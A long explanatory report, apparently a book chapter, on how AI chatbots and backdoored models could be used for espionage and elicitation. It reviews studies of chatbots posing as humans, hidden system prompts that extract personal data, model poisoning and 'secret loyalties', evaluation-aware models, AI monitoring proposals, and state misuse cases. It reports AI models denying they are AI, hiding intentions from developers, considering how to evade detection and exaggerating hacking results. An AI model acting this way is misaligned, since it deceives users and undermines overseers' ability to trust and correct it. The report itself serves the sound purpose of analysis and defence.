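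*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether tailoring a chatbot's persona to a person helps build rapport. The researchers recruited 210 Americans to discuss their own career worries with a chatbot, and analysed the results for 170. All the participants knew it was a chatbot. One group talked to an ordinary chatbot, and another to one that made brief, general remarks about itself. For the third group, the software invented five characters who had faced a similar worry, and each participant picked one to talk to.

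On a seven-point scale, people rated their bond with the matched character at 4.3 on average, compared with 2.9 for the ordinary chatbot and 3.3 for the one that made general remarks. They also found the matched character much more relevant to them. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the character may have caused some of this difference, because people tend to like what they have picked.

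But the participants who felt this closer bond did not reveal more. Oh and colleagues used a language model to score how personal each message was, from 0 to 3. After the characters appeared, people's messages averaged 0.78 with a matched character, 0.90 with the ordinary chatbot and 1.11 with the one that made general remarks. The matched group had also been slightly less open beforehand, so the characters may not have made anyone more guarded. The characters did affect when people opened up. After a matched character shared something personal, the participant's next message was also personal 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent after the character's other messages.

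For Ruth, this means a friend with a career like hers might seem easy to talk to but not learn much more from her than a friend with a less similar career would. Ratings of closeness are therefore a poor substitute for counting disclosures. However, the participants had come to discuss their careers, so they may already have been willing to say most of what they had to say.

### Longer than a week

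Gressel and colleagues stopped after seven days partly to avoid leaving people attached to someone who didn't exist. Covert conversations with scammers have lasted longer. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) built an AI that poses as a lonely victim and waits for scammers to make contact. One conversation lasted 28 days and moved from the social network Truth Social to WhatsApp. The scammer wrote "I'm very worried about you" when the AI stopped cooperating with an investment scheme.

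People supervised that system, and the scammer had a financial reason to keep writing and to overlook anything strange. The conversation still shows that an AI can keep up an invented life for four weeks with someone who asks for selfies and personal details. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers chose it as an example.

*Send to which account?* (2025) covers many more conversations but much shorter ones. Over five months, an AI posing as a victim started more than 2,600 exchanges with scammers, averaging about seven messages each. Just under half of the scammers answered the first message. The disclosure rate was about 32 percent, counting sensitive financial details such as the accounts scammers use to move stolen money. Scammers would rather hide these details from investigators, but they have to tell a victim where to send the money. Ruth, however, can enjoy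 a friendship without ever mentioning the test rig.

The longer trials in 2026 papers used chatbots that people knew were AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) includes a 28-day trial with 981 people, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the 21-day trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. An assigned AI friend may therefore be easier to give up than the "almost addictive" remark suggests. Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which an AI posed as an ordinary person's human friend for a month, let alone for the eight months that Marcella's emails lasted.

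### What the safeguards missed

AI companies generally want their models to admit to being AI when someone sincerely asks. Gressel and colleagues repeatedly asked OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models posing as a human friend whether they were AI, and the models denied it every time despite their safeguards. The researchers reported this to the companies in August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

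They also tested three moderation tools, which scan messages for harmful content. Because they couldn't ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, they had a model write 250 week-long conversations in the style of the scams, and experts checked a sample. None of the tools detected the scam. OpenAI's tool flagged 19 percent of the conversations and the other two flagged 2 percent or less, but every flag was a mistake. One tool, for example, classed a friendly joke about awkwardness as harassment.

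Meta's tool, Llama Guard 3, did catch 98 percent of fake tax demands, which contain threats and urgent requests for money. The romance scams were mostly kind, at least in the early stages tested, and the tools judged each message separately. Gressel and colleagues suggest looking at whole conversations for signs such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of investments. A spy's conversation with Ruth might never change subject so noticeably, because asking how the tests are going is normal for an engineer's friend.

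## Chatbots and models with hidden instructions

Questions about the tests would seem even more natural from Ruth's assistant than from a friend, because she opened it to get help with her test reports. She knows it is software, but she can't see the system prompt, the instructions that the operator gives the model before the conversation starts. Most system prompts are harmless, such as one that keeps a shop's chatbot on the subject of shopping. An intelligence service could use one to steer Ruth towards the subjects it cares about, or it could just read what she types without steering her.

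### Chatbots built to draw people out

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested the first method by randomly assigning 502 people to 12 chatbots, with 40 to 45 people using each. Each chatbot paired one of four strategies with one of three open-weight models: a small or large version of Meta's Llama 3, or a small model from the French company Mistral. Participants knew they were talking to AI and could choose the subject, but they learned only afterwards that the researchers were studying how much they would reveal. Software counted the personal details they gave, in 103 categories.

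| Strategy | What the chatbot did | Personal details obtained | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chatted, with no instruction to collect anything | Almost none | 3 |
| Direct | Asked openly for personal details | The most, level with user-benefit | 16 |
| User-benefit | Answered the person's question, then asked | The most, level with direct | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Answered, sympathised and told short stories about other people, then asked | Fewer than direct or user-benefit, but clearly more than ordinary | 4 |

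The last column comes from a sample of people who admitted giving false details. The researchers could check 41 of them, for instance against their profiles on the recruitment website, and 40 had given false details.

The researchers also offered 50 other people an optional form that promised a more personal chat in return for their personal details. Only 24 percent gave any, and the three people who filled in every field all gave false information. With the large Llama model, 97.5 percent of people gave personal details to the user-benefit chatbot and 93 percent to the reciprocal one. The comparison is slightly biased against the form, because people could skip it with one click but had to dodge each question in a chat separately.

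The paper's abstract calls the social strategies the most effective, although the reciprocal chatbots collected less information than the direct and user-benefit ones. The claim makes sense if the aim is to get true answers without alarming anyone. People rated the reciprocal chatbots as less of a privacy risk than those two types and trusted them about as much as the ordinary chatbots. They also found the reciprocal chatbots' questions as relevant and justified as the few the ordinary ones asked.

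All the chatbots with hidden instructions asked for personal details about equally often, so the number of requests doesn't explain why the reciprocal ones seemed safer. The reciprocal chatbots asked questions that followed from what the person had just said. One person who wanted honeymoon advice ended up explaining how the couple had met at 16 and that their mother still opposed the marriage. But a user-benefit chatbot asked someone who wanted career advice for their name and age, and another person was talking about their siblings when a chatbot suddenly asked for their contact details. People expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with direct chatbots and a fifth of those with user-benefit ones.

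Sympathy probably helped too, since several people praised the reciprocal chatbots' empathy and one compared the experience to messaging a friend. But the strategy combined several tactics, including reassurance about confidentiality, and the trial can't show which mattered most. The stories about other people may have been the weakest part. A few participants found them inauthentic, and one told the chatbot, "You're just an AI".

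An intelligence service would probably prefer the reciprocal chatbot, because a false answer can mislead the service and a suspicious user may stop using the assistant. The count of details also gives Ruth's age the same weight as her resentment over a missed promotion, although a case officer could look up her age and would learn much more from the resentment.

However, the participants mostly revealed ordinary facts such as their age, hobbies, country and job title. They mentioned their health or income less often, and nobody tested whether they would reveal an employer's secrets. Each person had only one session with a university's chatbot. A longer test could draw out more information, because an assistant that Ruth uses every day can wait for a subject to come up. It could also draw out less if she gradually noticed what the questions had in common.

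The choice of model also affected the results. The large Llama model obtained more information than the two small models, but people complained that it asked several questions at once. The Mistral model often asked for information in the first two or three exchanges and then stopped. Newer models follow long instructions better, so they would probably keep asking.

### Changing what people believe

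A hidden instruction can also be meant to change a user's mind. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask OpenAI's GPT-4o for advice on an everyday problem. Some of the chatbots had a harmful hidden incentive, some had a benevolent one, and some had none. The harmful incentives covered five subjects: making people depend on the chatbot, putting productivity above well-being, extracting data, selling things and shaping opinions.

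The study measured changes in belief, not disclosure, even in the part on data extraction. Participants rated their belief in a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges. In the data extraction part, someone might ask whether companies can be trusted with personal data and rate the statement that companies generally act in users' best interests. The researchers told participants not to enter names, addresses or passwords, so the results can't show how much they would have disclosed.

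The ratings moved up or down by 15.7 points on average. That average includes people whose chatbot had no hidden incentive, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief are a better guide, and they were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful incentive. Participants gave their second rating straight after the chat, and the change may not last.

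A service could use this kind of influence to prepare for collection. If Ruth's assistant convinced her that her employer's rules on outside software were excessive, she might paste in a report she would otherwise have kept back. No one has tested whether changing people's opinions in this way leads them to disclose more.

The study also suggests that scanning chats for manipulative language wouldn't reveal which ones changed people's beliefs. Shen and colleagues ran several existing detection methods on the conversations. A general rating of persuasiveness was weakly related to how far beliefs moved, and the other scores had almost no relation to it.

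### Running the service and reading the logs

A state can exploit an assistant in three main ways. It can run the service, force the company that runs it to hand over conversations, or arrange for someone to train a hidden behaviour into the model. Which of these would affect Ruth depends on where the model runs.

| How Ruth uses the model | Who holds her conversations | What a hidden behaviour in the model could do |
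|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | The developer | Steer the conversation or ask questions, with the answers going straight to the developer |
| Another company's product built on the model | That company, if it runs the model itself | Steer the conversation, but the answers don't automatically reach the developer |
| A copy on the pump company's own computers | The pump company | Steer the conversation, but it needs some other way to send anything out |

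The trial by Zhan and colleagues used the second arrangement. Their Llama chatbots ran on university computers, so the university held the logs and Meta received nothing. This matters for the debate about Chinese models, because a Chinese company receives what users type into its app, but not what they type into a downloaded copy of its model running on their own computers.

Whoever runs an assistant can usually read what people type into it, and this material can be valuable even if the assistant never asks for anything. Du and colleagues describe chat histories as rich stores of private information, including people's habits and secrets, and Zhan's team cites earlier research in which ChatGPT users had shared private medical records and payslips. People also reveal things about others. If Ruth asks for help with an awkward email to a colleague, the operator learns something about both of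 them.

A state could gather information through a custom chatbot on an existing platform, without building its own model or website. Zhan's team points out that OpenAI's store alone offers more than three million custom chatbots, and cites research showing that outside parties can collect and exploit users' conversations with them. An intelligence service could offer a free tool for tidying up engineering reports and wait for engineers to find it. As with Dickson Yeo's job adverts, the target would make first contact.

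The access and the users' openness are well established. None of this research shows that an intelligence service has set up such an assistant for this purpose, so that claim is conjecture. A service that only read the logs would be very hard to catch, because its assistant would ask no odd questions and outsiders who tested the model would find nothing wrong with it.

The drawback is that the service can collect only what people choose to enter. It might collect millions of conversations about recipes and homework before Ruth pasted in a test report, and she might never do so. The service could search its logs for the names of defence companies and give only the users who mention them a system prompt with follow-up questions. This would produce more useful answers, but a careful user might notice the questions.

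### Making a company hand over conversations

The second route is for a government to demand records from a company within its reach, which requires no deception by the company's engineers. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Other governments have such powers too. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that American intelligence used legal orders to obtain emails and chats from large internet companies through a programme called PRISM.

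These examples show that states can compel companies and have done so for other kinds of messages. They don't show that Chinese intelligence has obtained anyone's chatbot conversations. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says developers of Chinese models increasingly "answer to Beijing", citing state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Those ties give the government influence, but they aren't evidence that it has read any particular log. The committees also want Congress to restrict a foreign rival, which is a reason to look for specific evidence behind their general statements.

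Testing can't settle the question, because an evaluator can examine a model but not a company's private dealings with its government. A company under a secret order may also be legally barred from mentioning it.

A company can only hand over what it has kept, though, and its customers may be able to limit what it keeps. If the pump company runs a downloaded model itself, the developer has no conversations with Ruth to hand over, and the remaining worry is what the developer put in the model.

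### Training a hidden behaviour into the model

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a company's name. In the best-known early demonstration, Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

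In that experiment, the people who planted the backdoor controlled the training, but later work has shown that an outsider could plant one too. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of very different sizes. Adding more ordinary training data therefore didn't dilute the effect. In the main experiments, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is far less than espionage would require.

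In a 2025 case outside the laboratory, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code collections that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this gave users a way past the model's safeguards. One person working alone altered a major company's product, though outsiders can't be sure that developers will use their text or that it will have the intended effect.

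An insider has more control, and a state with influence over a developer may not need to sneak anything past it. Filters would do little to protect the developer's foreign customers, since the developer chooses both the filters and the training data. Even a developer that wants clean data can struggle to keep it clean. Banerjee and Aarne cite one attack in which an AI judge couldn't pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

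Banerjee and Aarne distinguish basic backdoors from sophisticated secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty would pursue someone else's interests in many situations without waiting for a trigger, and would adapt its behaviour to avoid detection. If Ruth mentioned her son's university fees, it might work out for itself that her money worries were useful to know. They think current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to do this, but might gain them soon.

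Models have kept improving since that assessment. Banerjee and Aarne also cite experiments in which models hid their intentions from their developers, so part of the behaviour already exists. Researchers have demonstrated basic backdoors, but a model that secretly and persistently works for a government is still a conjecture.

A model with a successful backdoor still needs a way to send information out. If it ran on the pump company's computers, it could persuade Ruth to describe the acoustic results, but her answer would stay on those computers. The model would need a tool such as email or web access, or would have to write flawed software that hackers could later exploit. This may explain why much of the work on hostile models concerns computer code, where the model's output can itself give hackers access.

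### What tests of Chinese models show

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested several Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), conducted with Britain's AI Security Institute, measures how well a model from the Chinese company Moonshot can carry out tasks such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST has since identified a model from another Chinese company, Zhipu, as the most capable open-weight model yet released for cyber tasks. The *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, based on tests in April 2026, places that model about eight months behind the leading systems. All three results concern the models' abilities, not their loyalty.

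Other evaluations have found political bias. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that in CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, according to NIST. Banerjee and Aarne consider such bias the least worrying form of tampering, because testers can find it by asking about sensitive subjects repeatedly. It shows that a state's preferences can end up in a model, but not that the model collects information.

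In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models were also far easier to hijack, meaning that an outsider could slip in instructions and redirect them. Any intelligence service could exploit such a model, even if its country had no part in building it. If Ruth's assistant reads a web page containing hidden instructions, it may start working for whoever wrote the page.

The strongest evidence that a model treats Americans differently comes from Booz Allen (2026), a US government contractor. It ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and one American one, varying who the user appeared to be. Simis' *What's in America's Code* reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for someone who seemed to work for the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had the largest reported increase, at about 130 percent.

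*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports a much smaller difference for Qwen3-Coder, whose code was 19 percent more likely to be hackable when the model was writing for an American defence contractor. The size of the effect evidently depends on how testers measure it. Booz Allen advises the government to block untrusted models and also sells it services, but that gives no reason to think its measurements are wrong.

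A difference in code quality doesn't establish that anyone planned it. The model might have picked up an association from its training data, or it might write worse code for any foreign military. Booz Allen included a persona working for a Russian defence contractor, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. That is a sensible way to start separating these explanations. The motive may not matter much to a customer whose software has been hacked, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to decide whether a state has planted a backdoor.

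Finding a backdoor by ordinary testing is mostly a matter of luck. Suppose that a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 normal prompts. An evaluator who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 10 percent chance of meeting it:

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

If the model reacts only when two triggers appear together, and each independently appears in one prompt out of 1,000, the chance falls to about 1 percent. An evaluator who can guess the trigger does far better, which is the advantage of testing with personas. Booz Allen did not have to rely on a US government employee turning up by chance. But any general test would probably miss a trigger consisting of the pump company's name, so the developer could still target Ruth's employer.

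Models may also behave differently during a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. American models have shown the same ability, so it isn't necessarily the work of a hostile government. But it makes a clean test result less reassuring, and the House report also warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

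A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. According to the same article, the Kimi K3 assessment showed that officials can test a new model with an ally and publish the results in days.

### Treating AI as a possible insider

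If tests can't prove that a model is trustworthy, an organisation can monitor how the model uses its access. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) argues that intelligence agencies should monitor models much as they monitor their staff. Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, an American military college, is writing about AI systems that agencies choose to use. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would build AI co-workers into its analysis software within a couple of years to help draft key judgments.

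Graves sees counterintelligence as relevant when an AI system has trusted access and some freedom to act, can influence what the organisation believes, and is hard to inspect. Graves doesn't extend it to every AI error, and treats a wrong answer as an accuracy problem and a hacked server as a cybersecurity problem.

Graves's best comparison is to Kim Philby, who spied for the Soviet Union while running the anti-Soviet section of British intelligence. Besides stealing secrets, Philby could influence how his service understood its enemy. An AI system that summarises reports has a smaller version of the same power, because it determines what an analyst sees first and what the analyst never sees. It could do damage by leaving out the wrong reports, even with no foreign government behind it.

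Graves proposes an AI counterintelligence officer who would keep track of which systems had handled which data and which reports they had helped to write. The officer would compare a system's behaviour on routine and important work, and would vet it again from time to time, as agencies do with cleared employees. If a system proved unreliable, the officer would find out which past judgments it had affected, because repairing the model would not correct an intelligence estimate that a president had already read.

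These habits would be useful, but the comparison with human spies fails in several ways. Investigators look for debts, grievances and unexplained money because people who betray their employer usually have a reason. As Graves acknowledges, a model has no salary and cannot be passed over for promotion. The nearest equivalent to a background check is finding out who trained the model and on what data, which is more like inspecting a supplier's component than interviewing a recruit.

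A human spy also has to communicate with someone, and investigators may catch them visiting a dead drop. A model can carry a backdoor for years without any contact with the people who planted it. But to pass on secrets, it has to send data somewhere, and an organisation that controls its own network can record every connection the model makes much more easily than it could follow an employee home every night.

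Human insiders can change sides after their employer has vetted them. A model's parameters stay the same until somebody updates it, so it makes sense to repeat the checks at each update and whenever researchers discover a new kind of attack. Even without an update, hostile instructions in a document the model reads can temporarily redirect it.

The number of copies makes a larger difference. Aldrich Ames, who betrayed the CIA's sources to Moscow, could hold only one job at a time. Thousands of analysts might use the same flawed model, and they could all make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. But one successful inspection would expose every copy. Investigators can also give a model the same task twice and change only the customer's nationality, whereas they had no way to test whether Ames would have behaved differently without his debts.

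Graves thinks the ability to inspect models raises the standard of care that agencies should meet. Anthropic has a tool that translates some of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In safety tests, it suggested that two Claude models did not always say so when they believed they were being tested. In another case, a model had cheated on a training task, and the tool showed it considering how to avoid detection. Investigators had no such tool for Ames, who passed his polygraph tests. But the translation is only partial, and agencies need access to a model's internal workings to use the tool. They can get that access for open-weight models, but for closed models they depend on the developer.

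The threat of prison keeps some employees loyal, and a captured spy may name a case officer in return for a shorter sentence, but a backdoored model can't be deterred and may contain no information about who altered it. The FBI caught Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the bureau, because it obtained evidence from a Russian source. An agency might likewise learn of a backdoor from someone in the service that ordered it, which would support Mulligan's prediction that human sources will become more valuable.

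Graves's proposal works best for an agency that has chosen its AI systems and keeps records of their work. It would help Ruth's employer much less if she used a free assistant on her own phone, because the company might not know about it. If the assistant later turned out to belong to a foreign state, the company would need to find out everything she had typed, and the only complete record might be on that state's servers.

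## What state operators have been seen doing with AI

Most of the public evidence about spies and AI comes from the threat reports of AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because these companies can often read what state officers type into their assistants. Security companies such as Proofpoint add cases they find while protecting their customers.

OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. CyberScoop quotes the report's finding that the operators were mostly adding AI to "existing workflows" rather than designing new ones around it. Google had similarly said in January 2025 that government-linked users of its Gemini models were saving time but not gaining new abilities. AI has since taken over much more of some operations, but mainly the parts that don't involve a relationship with anyone.

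### Translation and office work

OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes a small group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Chinese, mostly during business hours in mainland China. The users posed as employees of Focus Lens News, BrightWave Media Europe and a consultancy called Visionary Advisory Group, which claimed to be in Turkey. Elsewhere they described all three as fronts for collecting intelligence.

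Many of their requests to ChatGPT were for social media posts and biographies for the invented staff. They also regularly asked it to translate messages that seemed designed to start a conversation and get information out of someone. They offered $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic and financial policy, about what Dickson Yeo's sources received for a whole report. They also had ChatGPT translate offers to buy classified documents.

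Some of the messages appeared on X as replies to journalists and researchers. Others looked like private messages, and OpenAI couldn't find them online. OpenAI had too little evidence to judge whether the social engineering worked, because anyone who agreed to talk would have done so in private. The public side of the operation went badly. Its only account with many followers looked hijacked, and the English version of the consultancy's website had the Chinese for "contact us" in its menu.

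State operators also use chatbots for ordinary office work. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a network, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write propaganda and then a performance review of its own campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations. ChatGPT refused to help the same user plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister.

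Russian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 also used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Such reports give investigators an unusually direct view of an operation, but the operators were trying to impress their bosses, and OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they didn't cause.

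### Files on possible targets

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several, people working for or with governments used Claude for tasks that resemble the spotting and assessing stages of the recruitment cycle.

One China-based operation compiled files on religious figures across Asia, including Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan and members of the Tibetan administration in exile. Its template called for each person's scandals and anything else that might serve as leverage (*zhuāshǒu*, roughly "grab handle"). Anthropic says a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of these investigations a month, work that once took many teams of analysts. In another case, an Iran-linked user built a tool that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the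 Jewish diaspora.

Yeo's contacts wanted the same sort of information about Americans, but he had to gather it one person at a time. However, Anthropic gives no example of anyone using these files to recruit a source, and a repressive government has other uses for them, such as pressuring its critics.

### Invented people with real people behind them

For years, North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. In June 2025, OpenAI described accounts whose behaviour matched these schemes, although it couldn't establish the users' nationality. The schemes' organisers tried to generate résumés automatically, with work histories and references to fit each job advert. Other users, who seemed to be contractors, used ChatGPT to help with applications, coding tests and live interview questions. The organisers also prepared material for recruiting people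 in the United States to receive company laptops.

An impostor who gets a remote job deals with colleagues every day, as "Ursula Richter" did in Bonn, but needs only a laptop at a plausible address and someone to appear on video calls. Applicants used ChatGPT to invent their work histories. OpenAI didn't report seeing them use it to manage friendships at work, and it couldn't tell how often the applications succeeded.

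A convincing persona doesn't require AI. *Hallucinating Credibility* (Proofpoint, 2026) was the first public report on TA419, a China-aligned hacking group that impersonated experts on AI policy. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) describes emails sent in the names of Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist. Earlier that year, the hackers had posed as a senior Anthropic employee to contact a think-tank analyst.

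The operators' first emails were harmless. Some invited the recipient to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" that didn't exist, and others asked for help with a Senate committee's report on export controls. Only people who replied received a link to a fake login page. By then, they had already agreed to help someone who seemed important, which is the commitment Burkett says case officers try to obtain.

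Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026) reports fewer than ten targets. One person can easily write to that many people, and none of these accounts mentions TA419 using AI. Proofpoint linked the group to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). China has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

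Two other operations had to keep people's trust for longer. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. The Russians used a made-up identity to control a Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These recruits produced much of the center's published research, and NPR adds that the operators claimed to have had them interview experts.

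An expert who checked one of the center's researchers would have found a real person doing honest work. The campaign's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, and nobody has shown that it passed the interviews to an intelligence service. But an intelligence service could use the same arrangement to collect information, and would need AI only for the paperwork. OpenAI thought that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled" those from before AI.

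The Iranian campaign published nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and prepare pitches to editors. The Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles under four of these names. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write such authentic-looking articles a few years ago. OpenAI thought the operators might be a company working for hire, but couldn't identify them.

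### Fake accounts by the hundred

With AI, operators can run hundreds of fake accounts without hundreds of people. Anthropic found that an Istanbul technology company was selling access to a platform with about a thousand fake X accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysia. Anthropic also linked, with high confidence, a network of about 300 accounts to officials of the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network from China that joined an American argument about data centres while hiding who was behind the network.

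These accounts addressed the public through posts, likes and replies. Running them doesn't require keeping track of what a particular person said last week. Most of the content from the influence operations that Anthropic found attracted little or no genuine interest.

In June 2026 Anthropic banned a user working for, or on behalf of, S2T, which public records suggest is an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The user had created more than 255 fake social media identities and was building a system to profile people in Iran and the Gulf. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories published details from an S2T brochure offering fake accounts that could enter private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and prepare for hacking. Claude's output could have made such accounts look more genuine, but Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used them against real targets.

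A network of friends can also make a single persona more believable, as Mia Ash's photographer friends did. An operator who already controls hundreds of accounts could use them as friends for a new persona, and those accounts would never ask it questions.

### Break-ins with little human help

AI has worked most independently in hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. The operators used Claude to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. Only a small number of break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work.

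Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that they could use to check its account or look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, of the security company Phobos Group, didn't believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The percentage of the work done by AI is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't measure how much that work mattered. For example, choosing the 30 organisations took little time but determined what the operation was for.

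Anthropic's 2026 account includes technical traces for many of its cases, which addresses some of the complaints. One of these cases is GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic connects to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. AI-run workflows prepared and sent phishing emails, then checked whether anyone had fallen for them.

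Anthropic says in one place that the human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows, and in another that a human made each targeting decision. Both can be true if a person chose the targets and software handled the correspondence. But the correspondence was a single deceptive email, so there was no ongoing relationship to maintain.

The same group took over WhatsApp accounts and copied their conversations in bulk. It targeted at least two former senior Ukrainian officials this way. An operator who can read Ruth's messages to her real friends has less need for a fake friend until he wants to ask her something. The stolen messages can also help him build a fake friendship later, because years of private conversations would reveal her resentments better than a public profile.

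### A recruiter who didn't speak Arabic

The state operation that came closest to cultivating a source was a Chinese one that Anthropic calls GTG-14010. It targeted people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units that had recently joined the new Syrian army. The Chinese government regards these units as terrorist groups. The operator worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic.

The operator began with messages that other software had collected from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned these into profiles and picked out people who were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. The operator also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Those relatives would be useful for coercion only to someone who could call on China's domestic security services.

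Claude then helped plan an approach lasting several days. It scored candidates by how approachable they seemed, drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. It also played an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked the messages for mistakes in dialect or military vocabulary and considered how the target would react. The operator offered money for reports on the units. Finally, Claude put the results into a format that Anthropic suspects was meant for a case officer.

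The case covers most of the recruitment cycle, from spotting to the offer of payment. It also supports SCSP's forecast that China would use AI to make up for a shortage of officers with experience abroad. A person directed the conversation but couldn't judge the Arabic. Claude both wrote the messages and vouched for them, so the person had less control over the wording than that role suggests. If Claude had made a mistake and failed to catch it, the mistake would have reached the target.

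Anthropic doesn't say how many people replied, whether anyone took the money or what the operator learned. It is confident that the operation served the Chinese government's interests, but has low confidence in its judgment that a contractor was working for state security. Claude refused several requests, including help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas on a large scale. Those refusals may have helped keep the operation small, though the operator could have taken the same requests to another model.

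### Where the AI did the talking

An AI agent held conversations itself in an operation that Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition group in exile. The operators copied a real activist's Telegram account and had the agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. They then told the agent that it was him, and it discussed politics with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know that AI was involved.

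The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and wrote psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. An intelligence service would want similar profiles from a covert friendship. But the agent didn't have to win anyone's trust, because it took over relationships that the activist had already built. Anthropic doesn't say how long any conversation lasted or how often a person intervened. A committee approved some of the operation's work, although the agent could keep producing material without someone directing each session.

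The largest example is a fraud run by a China-based company. It advertised its more than 20 dating apps as fully human, but Claude played most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The company instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated.

About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the company paid to do what Claude couldn't, such as appear on live video calls and follow users on social media. Software tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress, although Anthropic mentions only a small number of such exchanges in the sample it examined. Gressel's volunteers had said in questionnaires that they could confide in an AI they took for a person, and these users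 did so in practice.

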